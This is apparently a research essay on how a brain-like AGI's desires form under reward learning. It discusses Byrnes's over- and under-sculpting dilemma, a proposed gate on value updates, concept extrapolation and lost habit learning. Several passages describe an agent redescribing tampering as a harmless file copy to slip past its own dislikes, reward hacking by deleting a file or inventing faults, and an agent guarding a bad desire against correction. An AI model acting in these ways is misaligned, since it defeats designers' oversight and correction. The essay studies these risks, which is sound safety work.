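A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argued that path-dependence is unavoidable, because an agent can learn to associate reward with almost anything. For example, an agent that gets reward whenever someone is stabbed will come to like sudoku if an overseer stabs a person each time the agent solves one. The commenter therefore proposed teaching an AI its values gradually, as parents teach a child, instead of relying on a perfect reward function.

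Byrnes agreed that training matters as well as the reward function, but he disagreed that early lessons usually last. A mouse learns to like the smell of cheese because it eats cheese after smelling it. If the smell is no longer followed by cheese, the mouse soon stops liking it. He also cited studies of identical twins, whose personalities are about equally similar whether they grow up together or in different families within the same country. In his view, an animal's desires mostly reflect its reward function and current environment, and early lessons that persist regardless are exceptions.

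This argument counts against a gate, because the mouse forgets its old lesson only by continuing to learn. Wherever a gate suspends value updates, the agent keeps whatever attitude to reward it happened to have when updates stopped, whether that is indifference, a slight attraction or an unreasonable fear.

Byrnes nevertheless calls path-dependence a minor danger. People can still make some guesses about what an agent will want, and he thinks the problem applies mainly to agents that lock in their own desires. He sees one advantage in letting desires match the reward function fully. Designers can read the function and look for strategies it would reward, although they will miss some, just as a person can't predict the next move of a strong chess program. If the agent's updates stopped partway, designers have no written function that describes its desires.

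### Concepts that change while their value stays fixed

Byrnes is more worried about what he calls concept extrapolation. Designers want an agent to value things like helpfulness, but helpfulness is a loose bundle of associations that changes as the agent learns. If the value attached to the bundle stays fixed, the agent's motives can change even if nobody updates its desires.

Suppose a household robot has learned that helping its owner means both doing what she asks and leaving her better off. So far, the two have always gone together. The robot's value function could give each a weight of 0.5, or give one a weight of 1 and the other 0, and all of these weightings predict its past rewards equally well. Then the owner asks for something that would harm her. The plan scores 1 for obedience and −1 for her welfare, so its value is 0, 1 or −1, depending on the robot's weights. A new reward could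 settle which weights are right, but the robot won't learn from it if the gate is closed when it arrives.

How often suspension blocks useful learning depends on what the detector counts as a thought about reward. If it flags only thoughts about the reward signal, the robot would keep learning about helpfulness most of the time. Flagging thoughts about the owner's approval as well will block many of the lessons that would refine the robot's idea of help.

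The problem can also appear without warning. Byrnes describes an agent that has been scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book and becomes convinced that everything has a mind. When it applies its old values to this new belief, it may no longer value human lives more than rocks.

People face similar questions, such as whether it would help to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. Byrnes thinks a person would consider the case from several angles, notice how each one felt, and eventually reach a view. An artificial agent might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing.

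He suspects that people underestimate the difficulty because words like "flourishing" and "helpfulness" largely mean "good". When people ask whether a strange future would count as human flourishing, they consult their own moral reactions, so applying the concept seems to give sensible answers. An agent that learned the concept from human speech would not have those reactions.

One commenter replied that much of human morality comes from culture and explicit reasoning rather than instinct. For most of history, few people objected to slavery, even when they saw slaves suffer every day. Utilitarian concern for all beings came later, through argument, and some people now feel it strongly. The commenter said that models like Claude Opus already reason well about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, and would rather give power to such a model than to a randomly chosen person. Another commenter guessed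 that Claude 4 Opus would agree with Byrnes's considered moral judgements more than most people would.

Byrnes accepted that current language models are basically fine as people use them now, but attributed this mainly to their training on human text. He expects later systems to rely more on reinforcement learning or not to imitate human text at all. He also thinks people absorb culture because their innate drives make them want to, and that even utilitarian concern for strangers draws on ordinary compassion. But he said the first commenter's reply had made him wonder whether he had been thinking about the supposed illusion the wrong way.

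The commenters make a good case that an agent could learn from culture what people would consider helpful in a new situation, but an agent can understand what its designers want without wanting it too. In the first commenter's account, new moral ideas become motivating when people carry them from their world-model into their value function. This transfer requires value updates, so a brain-like agent could benefit less from it the more often a gate suspends those updates.

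Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by finding concepts precise enough to keep their meaning however much the agent learns. Byrnes doesn't think this is hopeless, but he knows of no concept that is precise enough, safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly, and useful for protecting society against other dangerous AIs.

Byrnes concludes that the choice between over-sculpting and under-sculpting is "pick your poison". People who worry about over-sculpting mostly agree it would lead to obvious disaster, but they disagree about under-sculpting. Some expect it to be just as bad, while others expect slow drift or a merely disappointing future. Byrnes leans towards the worse outcome but admits he has no crisp argument for it. A gate would make the choice less stark than stopping all value updates, because it suspends only some of them, but an agent with a gate could still have both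 problems at once.

### Planning around a present dislike

Suppose designers manage to give an agent a dislike of misleading people, or of thinking about its reward. A commenter argued that a capable planner would find ways around such preferences if they respond only to the present situation. In the commenter's example, a person's quickest way to work goes through a passage that smells terrible, so they put on a mask that filters the air and walk through. Their dislike gives them no reason to avoid the mask, because it is a reaction to the smell and not a wish to stay out of the passage.

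A planner might similarly describe a plan to itself in a way that doesn't trigger the dislike, for example by thinking of tampering as copying a file from one directory to another. The commenter thought an agent with long-term goals would treat its present dislikes as obstacles, and might even train them away.

Byrnes answered that a preference about the present can still be real. A runner may want to avoid stubbing her toe because it would slow her down in a race, but also because it hurts. An agent could likewise have both strategic and immediate reasons to avoid getting caught in a lie. The commenter accepted that immediate dislikes could help when the agent's task isn't extremely hard, because the first workable plan it found might then be acceptable.

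The objection applies better to the penalty on thoughts about reward than to the gate. The penalty makes some plans unpleasant, so an agent that has another reason to tamper may look for a way around it. The gate doesn't make any plan unpleasant, so an agent that is indifferent to reward and content to let its desires change would have no reason to evade it.

### What the agent would learn more slowly

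Suspending value updates could also make an agent less capable. Byrnes expects the loss to be limited, because an agent can use foresight and planning, which don't require new desires. Learned habits do require value updates, but he regards them as partly a way to store the results of planning so that the agent needn't repeat it.

Those stored results can save a lot of work. If a job has ten steps with three options at each, an agent that evaluates only the final outcome must compare $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences. If it has already learned how promising each option is at each step, it needs only 30 comparisons. Byrnes has said elsewhere that an omniscient agent could manage without learned values for useful intermediate steps, but that this is probably unrealistic for actual agents.

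A gate would not affect most of these habits, since an agent can do most jobs without thinking about its reward. An agent whose work is about reward, such as one that designs reward functions for other programs, would lose the most. If the detector couldn't distinguish the agent's reward from the programs' rewards, the agent would keep learning facts about the work but form almost no new habits.

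Byrnes also suggests a ceiling on the strength of new desires, which would reduce this drawback. The agent could then learn to value one method of testing reward code at 0.08 and another at 0.05. That difference is enough to choose the better method, and both values are too small to outweigh the agent's desire of 1 to respect its designers' decisions. However, the designers would have to allow some value updates while the agent thinks about reward, and limit the combined weight of many small desires as well as the weight of each one.

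### Reporting a fault in the reward

Designers want an agent to think about its reward in some situations, and the gate can block what they want it to learn there. Suppose an agent is fixing memory leaks in a program and notices that it would earn full reward for deleting the whole file. It reports this fault in its reward function, and an engineer gives it a reward of 1. Because the agent is thinking about its reward function, the gate is closed and the habit of reporting faults gains no value. If another agent deletes the file while thinking only about memory leaks, its gate is open and it learns to value deleting files.

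The designers could still ask the first agent to report such faults. If it already values doing what they ask, it will see reporting as a way to do so. They could also train the detector to leave the gate open for reports, but then the agent might learn to invent faults to earn the reward for reporting them.

A similar problem affects the later stage of Byrnes's handoff, when the agent should understand and endorse the way its designers change its desires. Endorsing that process involves thinking about reward, so a hard stop would prevent the designers from rewarding the endorsement. They also can't count on the agent to reach it by reasoning from its other desires. Byrnes argues that an agent that wants to obey the law will probably also want to keep that desire, because keeping it helps ensure that the agent obeys. The same reasoning would lead an agent with a bad desire to protect that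 desire from correction. The designers would have to instil a willingness to accept correction before the gate took effect, or find the relevant concept in the agent's world-model and set its value by hand.
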